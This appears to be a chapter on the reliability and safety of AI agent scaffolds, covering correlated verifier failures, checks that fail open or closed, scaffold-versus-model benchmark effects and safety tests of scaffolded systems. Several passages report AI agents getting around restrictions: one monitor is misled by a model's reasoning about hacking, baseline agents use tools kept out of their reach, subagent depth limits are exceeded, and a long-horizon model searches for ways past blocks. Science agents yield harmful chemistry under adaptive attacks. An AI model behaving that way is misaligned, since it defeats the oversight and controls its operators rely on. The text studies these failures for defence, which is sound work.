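If a model gets 5% of steps wrong and a verifier misses 10% of errors, 0.5% of steps end in an undetected error. That figure assumes the model and verifier fail independently. In a *common-cause failure*, one fault defeats several supposedly separate protections at once. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) gives a simple formula for a verifier's effective catch rate, *q*(1 − *ρ*), where *q* is its catch rate when it fails independently and *ρ* is the probability that it shares the cause of the model's error. With *q* at 90% and *ρ* at 20%, the verifier catches 72% of errors, and undetected errors rise from 0.5% of steps to 1.4%. At the same *ρ*, a verifier that would otherwise catch every error misses 20% of them.

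Several parts of a scaffold can fail together from a common cause. If the invoice agent and its model-based checker both call the same provider, an outage there stops both. The cause may also be a shared instruction. If both prompts state that all amounts are in euros, the agent reads an invoice for 4,200 dollars as 4,200 euros and the checker agrees. In Claude Code, a length limit in a shared prompt lowered the results of two different models, so using one to check the other would not have avoided the problem. A shared model is a common cause too, as the correlated errors of voting models illustrate.

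Shared data can be harder to spot. Suppose a fraudster gets a supplier's bank account changed in the company's records. The model checks the invoice against those records, the verifier checks the payment against them, and the guard's list of approved accounts comes from them, so all three approve the payment. The clerk's telephone call helps only if she gets the number from a source other than those records. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (2026) draws on a proof that a component which receives only the checkers' reports cannot distinguish independent confirmation from several copies of one piece of evidence. The scaffold therefore has to record the source of the data used in each check.

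A checker can also adopt a false belief from the agent it checks. Anthropic tested whether several kinds of monitor would have caught the hacking incidents. Its new monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour. A set of monitors that reviewed the models' written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated and no one was being harmed.

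Checking only the cases where votes disagree saves effort, but it can miss errors that have a common cause. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* gives an example with its nine voters. Each voter usually errs 20% of the time, a shared failure occurs in 10% of cases, and the verifier errs 2% of the time. If the shared failure makes each voter wrong 80% of the time, checking the close votes leaves 7.9% of results wrong, compared with 9.1% for the same number of random checks. If it makes each voter wrong 90% of the time, checking the close votes leaves 10.0% wrong and random checking leaves 9.4%, because the shared errors then seldom produce a close vote. The invoice company should therefore use some of its checks on results that nobody disputes.

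### Failing open and failing closed

When a check times out, crashes or returns something the scaffold can't read, it *fails open* if the action still goes ahead and *fails closed* if the action is stopped. The company's payment guard has to fail closed.

A missing check has the same effect as one that always fails open, and missing checks are common. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, examined 496 places where 40 open-source agents call a model. Nearly half of the models' outputs determined what the program did next or ran as code. At 82% of these places the program had some check before and after the call, but only 5.3% met every requirement implied by the call's purpose. An AI model drew up those requirements and human reviewers checked them, so the 5.3% depends partly on how demanding the list was. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat the presence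 of checks as evidence of safety.

Failing closed prevents unchecked actions but can disable the system without anyone noticing. *Viva La Vida* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) describes a system built to search for a proof of an open problem in coding theory. It accepted a proof only if verifiers based on three different models all approved. In 10 of 12 reviews, the Claude verifier returned an API error or a reply that the scaffold could not parse. The scaffold recorded each one as a rejection, so even a correct proof would have failed those reviews. The logs looked the same as if all three verifiers had read the proof and rejected it.

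The fault probably changed none of the 12 verdicts, because the GPT verifier rejected every attempt. The Gemini verifier approved three, each presented as a solution to the problem. Requiring the verifiers to agree was therefore useful, but the system would also have discarded a correct proof. Xu and colleagues recommend recording abstentions separately from rejections and alerting the operator as soon as a verifier abstains.

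The same system also had a limit that failed open with some models. Agents could start further agents to work on parts of the problem, to a maximum depth of five. The limit held with GPT-5.4, but the depth reached 8 with Claude Opus 4.7 and 108 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Again, nothing in the output revealed the fault, and Xu and colleagues found it only by tracing every model call.

When a check doesn't run properly, whether the action should go ahead depends on how much harm it could do. *The Alignment Flywheel* (2026) proposes a design for such systems in which a high-risk action stays blocked if its safety check times out, and the case goes to the front of the review queue. A lower-risk action may go ahead, but the scaffold must log and escalate it. Repeated timeouts switch the whole system to a restricted mode. While a checker is down, the invoice company could hold every payment but still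 let the agent choose a bookkeeping account, since an accountant can correct the entry later. It would also need an alarm for a growing queue, because a clerk who suddenly has 500 invoices to approve may stop reading them closely and no longer be a reliable backup.

### How often teams of agents fail to recover

Researchers have counted failures mainly in systems where several agents work together. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises a 2025 taxonomy called MAST, which drew on more than 200 records of runs in seven frameworks. Specification problems made up 42% of the failures, misalignment between agents 37% and problems in checking the work 21%.

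*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, October 2026) reports a larger count, covering 3,211 failed debates between agents. One debate could contain several failures. In 94.9% of the debates, the agents failed to recover from an error or to accept a correction, and in 83.4% there was a problem in how they reached agreement, such as settling on an answer too early. The 94.9% figure is less striking than it sounds, because a debate that ends with a wrong answer has almost by definition failed to recover.

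Of 500 debates that ended correctly, 91.2% still contained at least one error. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35%, but agents stuck to a wrong view of the problem in 60% of failed debates and only 8% of successful ones. The models were open-weight and some were small, so these percentages may not hold for the best current systems.

Pitre and colleagues also found that increasing a team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. The larger teams made fewer reasoning errors but more often suppressed a correct minority answer. Teams built from a single model had more trouble recovering than mixed teams, perhaps because their members shared blind spots. Letting the agents search for outside documents made the largest difference, cutting the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require several facts.

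## How much of a system's performance comes from its scaffold

A developer can measure how much a scaffold contributes by removing it or by replacing it with another good one. The two experiments produce very different results, and both can change with the model. In the Leni study, most of the gain came from the structure around the model, but that result is for one model, compared against a baseline with almost no scaffold.

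### Main effects and interactions

Suppose the invoice company tests an older and a newer model, each with a short prompt and then in its full scaffold. Here are two invented sets of results, as the share of invoices right:

| | Short prompt | Full scaffold | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Case A, older model | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
| Case A, newer model | 70% | 90% | 20 points |
| Case B, older model | 60% | 90% | 30 points |
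| Case B, newer model | 88% | 94% | 6 points |

The *main effect* of the scaffold is its average gain across the models, which is 20 points in case A and 18 in case B. The scaffold and the model *interact* when the gain depends on the model. They don't interact in case A, but in case B the older model gains 24 points more from the scaffold than the newer one.

When the scaffold and the model don't interact, credit is easy to divide. In case A, the company gains 30 points by moving from the older model with a short prompt to the newer model in the full scaffold. The scaffold adds 20 of them and the model 10, whichever the company changes first. In case B, the two interact, and the total gain is 34 points. If the company adds the scaffold first, it gains 30 points, or 88% of the total, and the newer model then adds 4. If it changes the model first, it gains 28 points and the scaffold then adds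 6, or 18%. Both calculations are correct, so no single percentage describes the scaffold's contribution in case B.

An average effect near zero can also hide large effects on individual models. *SciWorkBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 98 scientific tasks in both Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Moving from Codex to Claude Code raised GLM-5.3-Flash's score by 14.1 points and Kimi K3's by 6.6, but lowered Seed2.1 Pro's by 5.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash's by 15.5. The average change was about a tenth of a point. GLM did better in Claude Code in every scientific field tested and Gemini did worse in every one, so those two changes are unlikely to be due to chance.

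Whether an interaction between model and scaffold appears also depends on the scale used. A scaffold that halves errors raises one model's accuracy from 60% to 80% and a better model's from 98% to 99%. The gain is 20 points for the first model and 1 point for the second, but for a company that counts wrong payments, the scaffold halves the number with either model.

### Removing the scaffold

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali et al., 2026) examines a test in which an agent collects trade records from an unreliable data service. The agent has to fetch every page, retry after errors, drop duplicates and totals, and submit a clean list. In the published version, the scaffold did all of this. Agents based on Kimi and Claude both averaged 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no model scored 96.8.

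The team then handed these jobs to the model and ran seven models on one task, five times in each version. They compared the submitted records with the true ones and scored them from 0 (none right) to 1 (a perfect list). With the full scaffold, all seven models submitted identical files and scored 1. Without it, Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 still scored 1, GPT-4o fell to 0.4, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B fell to 0.

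Some of the failures were clerical. Llama fetched most of the records in another version of the test, but in this one it could not produce a valid submission. GPT-4o sometimes asked for page 0, an off-by-one mistake. In 30 further runs, it succeeded in the 14 where it then tried another page number and failed in the other 16. A line of code in the scaffold could have corrected the page number. The stronger models could also fail without the scaffold. GPT-5 averaged 0.93 over five tasks, but its worst run scored 0.

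A scaffold can also make up for a smaller model. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models built scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini. On all four benchmarks, GPT-5.4-mini with the best of these scaffolds scored higher than GPT-5.4 called directly.

Removal experiments are easy to spoil because an agent may find the parts the experimenter meant to remove. *Kepler* (2026) describes a system that plays the puzzle games in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. To measure how much the scaffold contributed, the developers gave six baseline agents only the most basic tools, but left the full set elsewhere on the same disk. All six agents found the full set, and each used those tools between 92 and 9,148 times. The developers had already published a claim that the scaffold's net advantage was "roughly zero". They withdrew it and now describe the scaffold's contribution as unmeasured.

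### Large gaps between scaffolds

Researchers have reported large performance differences between scaffolds even when neither is close to a bare model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, May 2026) collects many examples. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standardised scaffold called SEAL and 55.4% in Claude Code. Six leading models, all run in SEAL, differed by only 4.9 points. These figures come from a leaderboard published by the vendor Morph.

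The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs the same models in several scaffolds, shows even wider gaps. On a set of 50 software repairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-Agent, a scaffold designed for such work, and 34% in a general-purpose one. GPT-5's score fell from 46% to 12%, and o4-mini's fell by nearly 48 points.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues conclude that for long tasks and models of similar strength, the scaffold often matters more than the model. They tested this on 100 software repairs, running each combination twice:

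| Model | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

The average variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the average variance between models. The ratio is high largely because of the study's design. The team chose three models with nearly equal scores on a public leaderboard, and their minimal scaffold had no retries, no checks and no way to shorten a long history. Including weaker models or improving the minimal scaffold would have lowered the ratio.

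The team also counted six cases in which two models swapped places in the ranking when the scaffold changed. Three of these depend on a gap of half a point, which is one attempt in 200. A full scaffold beat a stripped one by 10 points on average, and the table is better evidence for that difference than for unstable model rankings.

### The rerun as a control

Agents vary from run to run, so two scaffolds will usually score somewhat differently even if neither is better. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, point out that almost all the published comparisons ran each configuration once, although scores from ten runs of one unchanged configuration on SWE-bench Verified had differed by up to 6 points. In October 2026 they reported an experiment that included the missing control, a second run of the same configuration on the same tasks (a *rerun*).

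They ran seven models in three scaffolds as their makers ship them. Claude Code and OpenCode are full products, while mini-SWE-agent gives the model a single command-line tool and never shortens the history. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, divided into the 45 hardest and 447 others, of which 445 could be scored. All seven models attempted the hard set, and four attempted the larger one. The agents had no internet access, because in early runs the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the official fix in 71% of their attempts.

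Liu and Han counted the tasks that an agent passed in one run and failed in another:

| Difference between the two runs | Hard tasks whose outcome changed (median) |
| --- | --- |
| None (a rerun) | 13% |
| Scaffold | 13% |
| Model | 26% |

Swapping the scaffold changed about as many outcomes as rerunning the same one. The agents also edited much the same files after a swap as after a rerun. If one scaffold were reliably better at certain tasks, it should have solved them in both runs while the other failed. With a Qwen model, there were 12 hard tasks that only one of two scaffolds solved in each run. The same scaffold succeeded both times on five of them, and a different one succeeded the second time on the other seven. When the two Qwen models ran in the same scaffold, there were 15 tasks that only one model solved in each run. The same model succeeded both times on 10 of them.

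Failing to find a difference does not show that none exists, especially in a small test. Liu and Han's test, with 45 tasks, would detect a 13-point gap only about half the time. The larger set gives firmer limits, with eight of its twelve comparisons of two scaffolds on the same model showing a difference within 5 points, even after allowing for chance. Averaged over four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, and the data rule out an average difference above 2 points.

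The two clear exceptions both involved OpenCode. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds. The likely cause is the limit on the length of a single reply. When a reply reached the limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. Cut-off replies ended 34 of OpenCode's attempts, and 33 of those failed. When Liu and Han ran 73 affected tasks twice with a higher limit, passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, though chance could explain the rise. The gain was six or seven tasks per run, or about 1.5 points on the full set, so the limit may not explain the whole deficit.

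With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode instead led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points over two runs. Liu and Han did not find a cause for this lead. On the larger set, the same model's scores in the two scaffolds were within 2 points of each other.

Comparing the scaffolds on a single run would have been misleading in at least one case. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of each other in the first run on the larger set. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant gap. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not statistically significant.

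### Cost and kinds of failure

Scaffolds with similar scores can differ widely in cost. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the hard tasks, Liu and Han found no detectable difference in success between Claude Code and OpenCode, but each solved task cost about three times as much in Claude Code. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive scaffold cost only 8% more per attempt than the cheapest.

Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every call, while mini-SWE-agent sends about 800. Sending fewer of these tokens does not always save money. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps per task, while Claude Code took 104. Mini-SWE-agent, the lightest scaffold, used the most tokens because each call resends the growing history.

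*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, July 2026) reported a far larger gap in token use. Vats and Golev ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks, once each. The largest difference in success rate between scaffolds was 8 percentage points for one model and 2 for the other, but OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, another coding agent.

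The direction of the gap is plausible, but its size is doubtful. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose's reported total averages about 750 tokens per turn, which is fewer than even mini-SWE-agent needs for its opening instructions. Goose's count therefore probably leaves out some of the text it sends repeatedly. Vats and Golev acknowledge that differences in accounting may explain part of the gap. Providers also charge much less for repeated text that they have stored, so using 40 times as many tokens would not usually cost 40 times as much.

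OpenCode and a third scaffold, OpenHands, had the same success rates, 50% with one model and 46% with the other, but they failed differently, which matters more for assurance. OpenHands submitted plausible but wrong solutions in 6 of 50 attempts with the first model and 8 of 50 with the second. OpenCode submitted no such solutions and ran out of time more often. For the invoice company, running out of time would usually be the safer failure.

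### Whether model rankings survive

A company choosing a model for its own scaffold often relies on rankings made using a different scaffold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) studied how well such rankings hold when the scaffold changes, using about 30,000 agent runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and a second collection.

The reliability of a ranking, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between the things ranked. For complete systems, each a model in a particular scaffold, reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 on the leaderboard's nine benchmarks. For the models alone, it ranged from 0.15 to 0.84. The same scores can therefore rank complete systems reliably while giving poor evidence about the models inside them.

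More test tasks hardly help, as the formula makes clear. With *t* tasks and *s* scaffolds, the reliability of a model ranking is

*M* / (*M* + *A*/*t* + *B*/*s* + *E*/(*ts*)).

Here *M* is the variance from lasting differences between models, *A* the variance from models suiting different tasks, *B* the variance from models suiting different scaffolds, and *E* the remaining variance. As *t* grows, the terms containing it shrink to zero, but *B*/*s* stays the same. Most of these benchmarks used only two or three scaffolds, and Hardy and colleagues calculate that adding unlimited tasks would raise reliability by at most 0.10.

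They also estimated how similar the ranking of the same models would be under two different scaffolds. Agreement ranged from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 on one where agents reproduce published research. These estimates are rough because there were so few scaffolds, and the web-browsing figure could plausibly be anywhere from almost 0 to 0.58.

### Competent scaffolds

Many of the largest gaps come from comparisons in which one scaffold lacked something the task needed. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a general-purpose scaffold was compared with one made for software repair. In another comparison that Liu and Han cite, a scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. The three scaffolds in Liu and Han's own study were all established tools for the work being tested. Using a competent scaffold can therefore improve performance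 a great deal, but which competent scaffold is used makes little difference on average.

This conclusion would be circular if "competent" just meant "scores well". A better test is whether the scaffold offers every action the task needs, passes replies and results on intact, and allows enough steps to finish. An engineer can check these points before seeing any scores. Mini-SWE-agent largely met them with very little code, while OpenCode failed to continue long replies with Qwen3.8-27B. So a scaffold may be competent with one model and not with another.

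The 9.5-point gap for Opus 4.5 is harder to explain this way, because both scaffolds were designed for coding agents. The gap may be specific to that pairing, and nobody reported a rerun to compare it with. The results also conflict on whether scaffolds change which tasks an agent solves. Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that the set of solved tasks varies more between scaffolds than between models, whereas Liu and Han found that swapping scaffolds changed it about as much as a rerun did. The leaderboard's scaffolds differ more in purpose, which may explain the disagreement.

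Most of the evidence for small effects comes from software repair. Liu and Han's three scaffolds also scored within 2 points of each other on spreadsheet tasks, but with only one model. In *SciWorkBench*, two leading products differed by about 15 points, and which one scored higher depended on the model. The invoice company therefore can't assume that an average effect near zero applies to its own pairing of model and scaffold.

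The company could find out by running two models in two scaffolds on the same invoices, then running all four combinations again. Two models in two scaffolds is the smallest design that Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept. *MedicalHarness* (2026) similarly divides the variation in scores on medical tasks into parts due to the model, the scaffold, their interaction and repeated runs. The company would need many invoices. With 445 tasks, Liu and Han can reliably detect a difference of about 5 points. Detecting a difference one-fifth as large takes 25 times as many tasks, so a difference of 1 point would take about 11,000.

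### Whether stronger models need less scaffolding

When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the model "needs less scaffolding". Earlier Claude models had struggled with the video game Pokémon FireRed even with extra tools, but Fable 5 finished it with a minimal scaffold that supplied only screenshots, without maps or navigation aids.

The game is a weak test of the claim because Anthropic published neither the scaffold nor the number of attempts. *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokémon* also notes that the scaffold for Claude's Pokémon runs had changed fairly often between models, so the scaffold improved along with the model.

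In July 2026, the blogger qingze built a scaffold of about 800 lines for *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*. The model, Fable 5, received a screenshot and its own notes, and could press buttons and rewrite the notes. Though minimal, the scaffold also managed the model's memory by having it summarise the history every 20 turns. Fable 5 won the game's first badge after 1,785 turns, for about $65, and the run stopped at 2,000 turns.

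The prompt told Fable 5 not to rely on what it remembered about Pokémon, but its reasoning included plans for events that the game had not yet shown. The model may therefore have used knowledge from training in place of some of the missing aids. It would have no such knowledge of the invoice company's suppliers.

In controlled comparisons, the scaffold's effect on performance varies between models. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, predicted that stronger models would vary less between scaffolds, then tested five models in three scaffolds. On the harder questions, Anthropic's stronger models varied more. Claude Opus 4.7, the most capable of them, had a gap of 28 points between its best and worst scaffold, compared with 22 for Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a gap of only 6 points, so capability alone does not explain the size of the gap.

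The 28 points exclude attempts that a software defect spoiled. If those attempts count as wrong answers, the gap for Opus is 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had different web tools from the other two, so part of the gap may come from the tools rather than from how the scaffold organised the work.

*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared mini-SWE-agent with OpenCode, a fuller scaffold, across ten open models and found that which models benefited most depended on the type of task. On software repair, OpenCode helped weaker models most, and its advantage shrank as models improved. On open-ended work, such as building a whole program, stronger models gained more because weaker ones could not use the extra features reliably. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) cites a test on models with 2 to 3 billion parameters in which a minimal scaffold could do worse than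 plain prompting.

Some parts become dispensable. When Liu and Han removed either the file-editing tools or the command line from Claude Code, the number of hard-set tasks Claude Opus 5 solved changed by at most one. With only 45 tasks, they could have missed a modest loss. Other parts may become more valuable. In the game Slay the Spire, Anthropic found that letting the model keep notes in files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's.

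A better model might not need the invoice agent's step-by-step prompts and reminders, which compensate for mistakes the current model makes. It would still need the scaffold to fetch purchase orders, confirm that a payment went through and hold payments to new accounts.

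## Safety tests of the model and of the whole system

Most of the safety scores that developers publish come from tests of the bare model, in which the model answers a question and a program or another model marks the answer. The invoice company will run the model inside a scaffold, which may change what the model agrees to do even if the model still gets as many invoices right.

### The missing premise

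Anyone who relies on a bare model's scores to judge a system is reasoning roughly like this:

1. In tests, the model refuses harmful requests.
2. The scaffold leaves the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, unchanged.
3. Therefore the system refuses harmful requests.

The conclusion can be false even if both premises are true, because the argument also needs the premise that the scaffold does not change what the model is asked. The scaffold may add instructions and documents to a request or divide it into several, and the model's reply depends on all the text it receives.

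Suppose a company receives an email with instructions to pay a supplier's new bank account today and keep the matter quiet. A bare model given the whole email would probably advise against paying. In the invoice agent, the call at step 9 may include only a supplier, an amount, an account number and an instruction to draw up the payment order, none of which is suspicious.

The scaffold also has to accept refusals. If its code treats a refusal as a failed call and retries, a model that refuses 98% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of complying at least once in 20 independent tries.

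### Four benchmarks, three scaffolds

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether models' safety scores stay the same when the models run inside a scaffold. Six leading models answered four safety benchmarks, first directly and then in three scaffolds, which gave 60,112 scored answers. The benchmarks cover social bias, common misconceptions, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever opinion the user expresses) and refusal. The refusal benchmark mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that look alarming, and a model should refuse only the harmful ones. Gringras registered the plan beforehand and treated differences of up to two percentage points as negligible.

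| Configuration | What happens to the question | Safe answers | Change (from unrounded rates) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bare model | One call answers it | 75.9% | |
| ReAct | The model may use a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search before it answers | 75.1% | −0.8 points |
| Critic | A second call criticises the answer, and the model may revise it | 75.0% | −0.8 points |
| Map-reduce | One call splits the question, others answer the parts, and a last call combines the answers | 68.6% | −7.3 points |

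The map-reduce scaffold lost information when it split questions into parts. Three of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the splitting call usually left out the answer options. When Gringras traced 150 questions through this scaffold, the splitting call received options for 75 of them, but only eight of the 423 calls that then answered the parts received any. The last call received the original question with its options, but also the answers that earlier calls had produced without them.

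Some of the bias questions are about who did something, but the passage does not identify the person, so the right choice is an option such as "not answerable". The model is more likely to name somebody when a call omits this option. Under map-reduce, DeepSeek V3.2's share of biased answers to such questions rose from 2.7% to 28.9%.

Gringras then put the options back into every call, with an instruction to consider them, and retested five models on 200 questions about bias and misconceptions. This recovered 91% of the loss for Claude Opus 4.6, 66% for DeepSeek, 63% for Mistral Large 2 and 40% for GPT-5.2, but none of it for Llama 4. Missing options probably explain much of the loss in most of these models, but the exact share is uncertain because the added instruction also changed the prompt.

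On 50 bias questions with DeepSeek, Gringras's map-reduce scaffold lost 28 points, while another implementation of the same design, built with the widely used agent toolkit LangChain, lost 4. In the LangChain version, the calls that answered the parts also received the original question. An integrator therefore can't judge a scaffold's effect on safety from its general type, but can log the text of every call and check that nothing important is missing. For instance, the invoice company could check whether the call that draws up the payment receives the note that a bank account changed three days ago.

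### What the averages hide

"Safe" means something different in each benchmark, and the 7.3-point loss combines changes in both directions. Map-reduce lowered scores by 19.3 points on misconceptions and about 8 points on bias, left the sycophancy score almost unchanged, and raised the refusal score by 8.4 points. Most of the loss therefore comes from wrong answers to factual questions. The average also gives more weight to benchmarks with more questions. If all four counted equally, the loss would be a little under 5 points.

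Even the gain on refusals may not be an improvement, because the benchmark has three harmless requests for every harmful one, and a system that refuses less of everything can score higher. Under map-reduce, the share of harmless requests that GPT-5.2 refused fell from 57.1% to 37.1%, but the share of harmful requests that Llama 4 refused also fell, from 94.4% to 83.2%.

The critic's small average loss also hides larger changes in opposite directions. Accuracy on misconceptions rose by 4.1 points, while accuracy on bias questions whose passage contains the answer fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. In another experiment, Gringras kept the number of calls fixed and changed only the wording of the review instructions. Strong instructions to look for bias lowered accuracy on the bias questions in all six models, by 2 to 22 points, and models more often answered "unknown" when the passage contained the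 answer. A reviewer added for safety can therefore make a system less accurate with little change in its average safety score.

Models also responded differently to the same scaffold. The clearest case is sycophancy, which Gringras measured in five of the models as the share of answers that resisted the user's opinion:

| Model | Bare model | Map-reduce | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 points |
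| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 points |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 points |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 points |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 points |

Opus 4.6 was the least sycophantic of the five models when tested bare but came third under map-reduce, so a company that chose it on the bare-model test would not get the least sycophantic map-reduce system. This may be because of how the models split the questions. Opus repeated the user's politics, values or opinions in its sub-questions half the time, and Llama 4 did so a quarter of the time. Opus resisted the user in 18.7% of cases when it repeated them and 46.0% when it did not. Gringras looked for this pattern only after seeing the results, and it does not establish a cause.

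A composite safety score would average over all these differences. Gringras estimated how reliably such a score could compare models, using a scale from 0 to 1 like the one Hardy and colleagues used for performance rankings. The estimate was 0.25, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.88 because the calculation covered only five models. The composite could therefore be anything from useless to very good. Gringras concludes that nobody should use such a score to decide whether to deploy a model, and proposes instead a table with a separate rate for each safety property in each configuration.

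The scaffold accounted for 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, and the choice of benchmark accounted for 15.1%. Scaffolds can still matter, since DeepSeek's accuracy on misconceptions differed by 47.5 points between its best and worst configurations.

Gringras's scaffolds were simple, and none of the benchmarks covered hacking, weapons or deception. Opus 4.6 was also the main model used to write the test software, which might have favoured it. When Opus is excluded, the loss under map-reduce is 5.6 points.

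### Harmful requests to science agents

Lost answer options are partly a problem of multiple-choice tests, which few users will give an agent. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, studied something closer to real misuse. They gave 50 requests for harmful chemistry to four GPT models, first on their own and then inside five agents built for chemistry and biology. GPT-5.5, one of the four models, judged whether each answer was harmful, and a request counted as successful if any of three tries produced a harmful answer.

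With GPT-5.2 and direct requests, which made no attempt to disguise their purpose, the results were:

| System | Requests with a harmful answer |
| --- | --- |
| Bare GPT-5.2 | 2% |
| STELLA | 2% |
| CACTUS | 4% |
| ChemToolAgent | 20% |
| Biomni | 24% |
| DrugAgent | 72% |

Since 2% is one request in 50, the results for STELLA and CACTUS are consistent with no change. The other three gaps are too large to be due to chance, but they shrank with newer models. With GPT-5.5, DrugAgent gave harmful answers to 50% of direct requests, and the bare model to 4%. With GPT-5.6-Luna, the figures were 28% and 10%, and with GPT-6-Luna, both were 4%.

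The gaps for the newer models were much larger under an adaptive attack, which revises its requests in response to the system's replies. The attack succeeded on 2% of requests to GPT-5.5 alone and on 38–60% of requests to the agents built on it.

These figures probably exaggerate what the scaffolds changed, because the adaptive attack worked unusually badly on the bare models. Lee and colleagues also tried two simple rewordings, and one of them succeeded on 26% of requests to bare GPT-5.5. A determined attacker would use whatever worked best against each system, so it is fairer to compare the most successful of the four approaches:

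| Model | Adaptive attack, bare | Adaptive attack, agents | Most successful approach, bare | Most successful approach, agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 36–76% | 56% | 36–76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 38–60% | 26% | 52–60% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 10% | 28–66% | 36% | 36–66% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 2% | 8–30% | 16% | 18–30% |

By this comparison, every agent built on GPT-5.5 was still at least twice as easy to exploit as the bare model. For the other models, the result depended on the agent.

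Some scaffolds reduced harmful answers. CACTUS lowered the adaptive attack's success rate on GPT-5.2 from 56% to 36%, and one rewording's success rate on all four models by 6 to 14 points. But on GPT-5.5, it raised the adaptive attack's success rate from 2% to 60%. The company therefore could not label CACTUS safe or unsafe without naming the model and the kind of request.

Lee and colleagues do not know which parts of the scaffolds caused these changes. Turning off the tools or memory in two of the agents changed the adaptive attack's success rate by 6 points or less. That suggests the cause is the instructions or the way the agents divide up work, but no experiment has isolated either. Scientific ability does not explain the pattern either. On 50 difficult science questions, GPT-5.2 scored 62% alone, 76% in STELLA and 28% in DrugAgent. DrugAgent, which gave the most harmful answers to direct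 requests, also had the lowest score.

That raises doubts about how dangerous DrugAgent's answers were. Only GPT-5.5 judged the answers, including its own, and no chemist checked whether they were correct. The adaptive attack ran only once on each system. The study is good evidence that a scaffold can weaken refusals, but a poor guide to how much the answers would actually help an attacker.

A system can also avoid giving harmful answers without refusing. Bare GPT-6-Luna explicitly refused 46% of the direct requests, on average over three runs, but 2.7% of its answers were harmful. In DrugAgent it refused 8.7%, and 1.3% of its answers were harmful. Some of the other answers may have been harmless because the chemistry was incomplete or wrong, and a more capable model would remove that protection. A safety test of an agent should therefore count refusals and failures separately.

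### Failures that appear only in long runs

Even a test of the whole system can miss failures if it ends too early. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. Staff observed unwanted behaviour that none of the earlier tests had revealed, and OpenAI paused access.

The trouble arose largely because this model often kept looking for a way around a restriction that blocked it, whereas earlier models usually stopped and reported back. In some runs each step looked acceptable, but the sequence led to something that nobody would have approved. A guard that examines one action at a time is weak against such sequences. For example, the invoice company requires approval for payments above 10,000 euros, but this guard would pass two payments of 6,000 euros for the same invoice.

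Before restoring access, OpenAI made four changes:

- It built new tests from the failures it had observed.
- It trained the model further, including on remembering instructions during long runs.
- It added a monitor that reviews the whole run so far and can pause it and alert the user.
- It made it easier for users to inspect and control a run.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be low in severity. Staff regained limited access, and OpenAI observed no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks before the July account.

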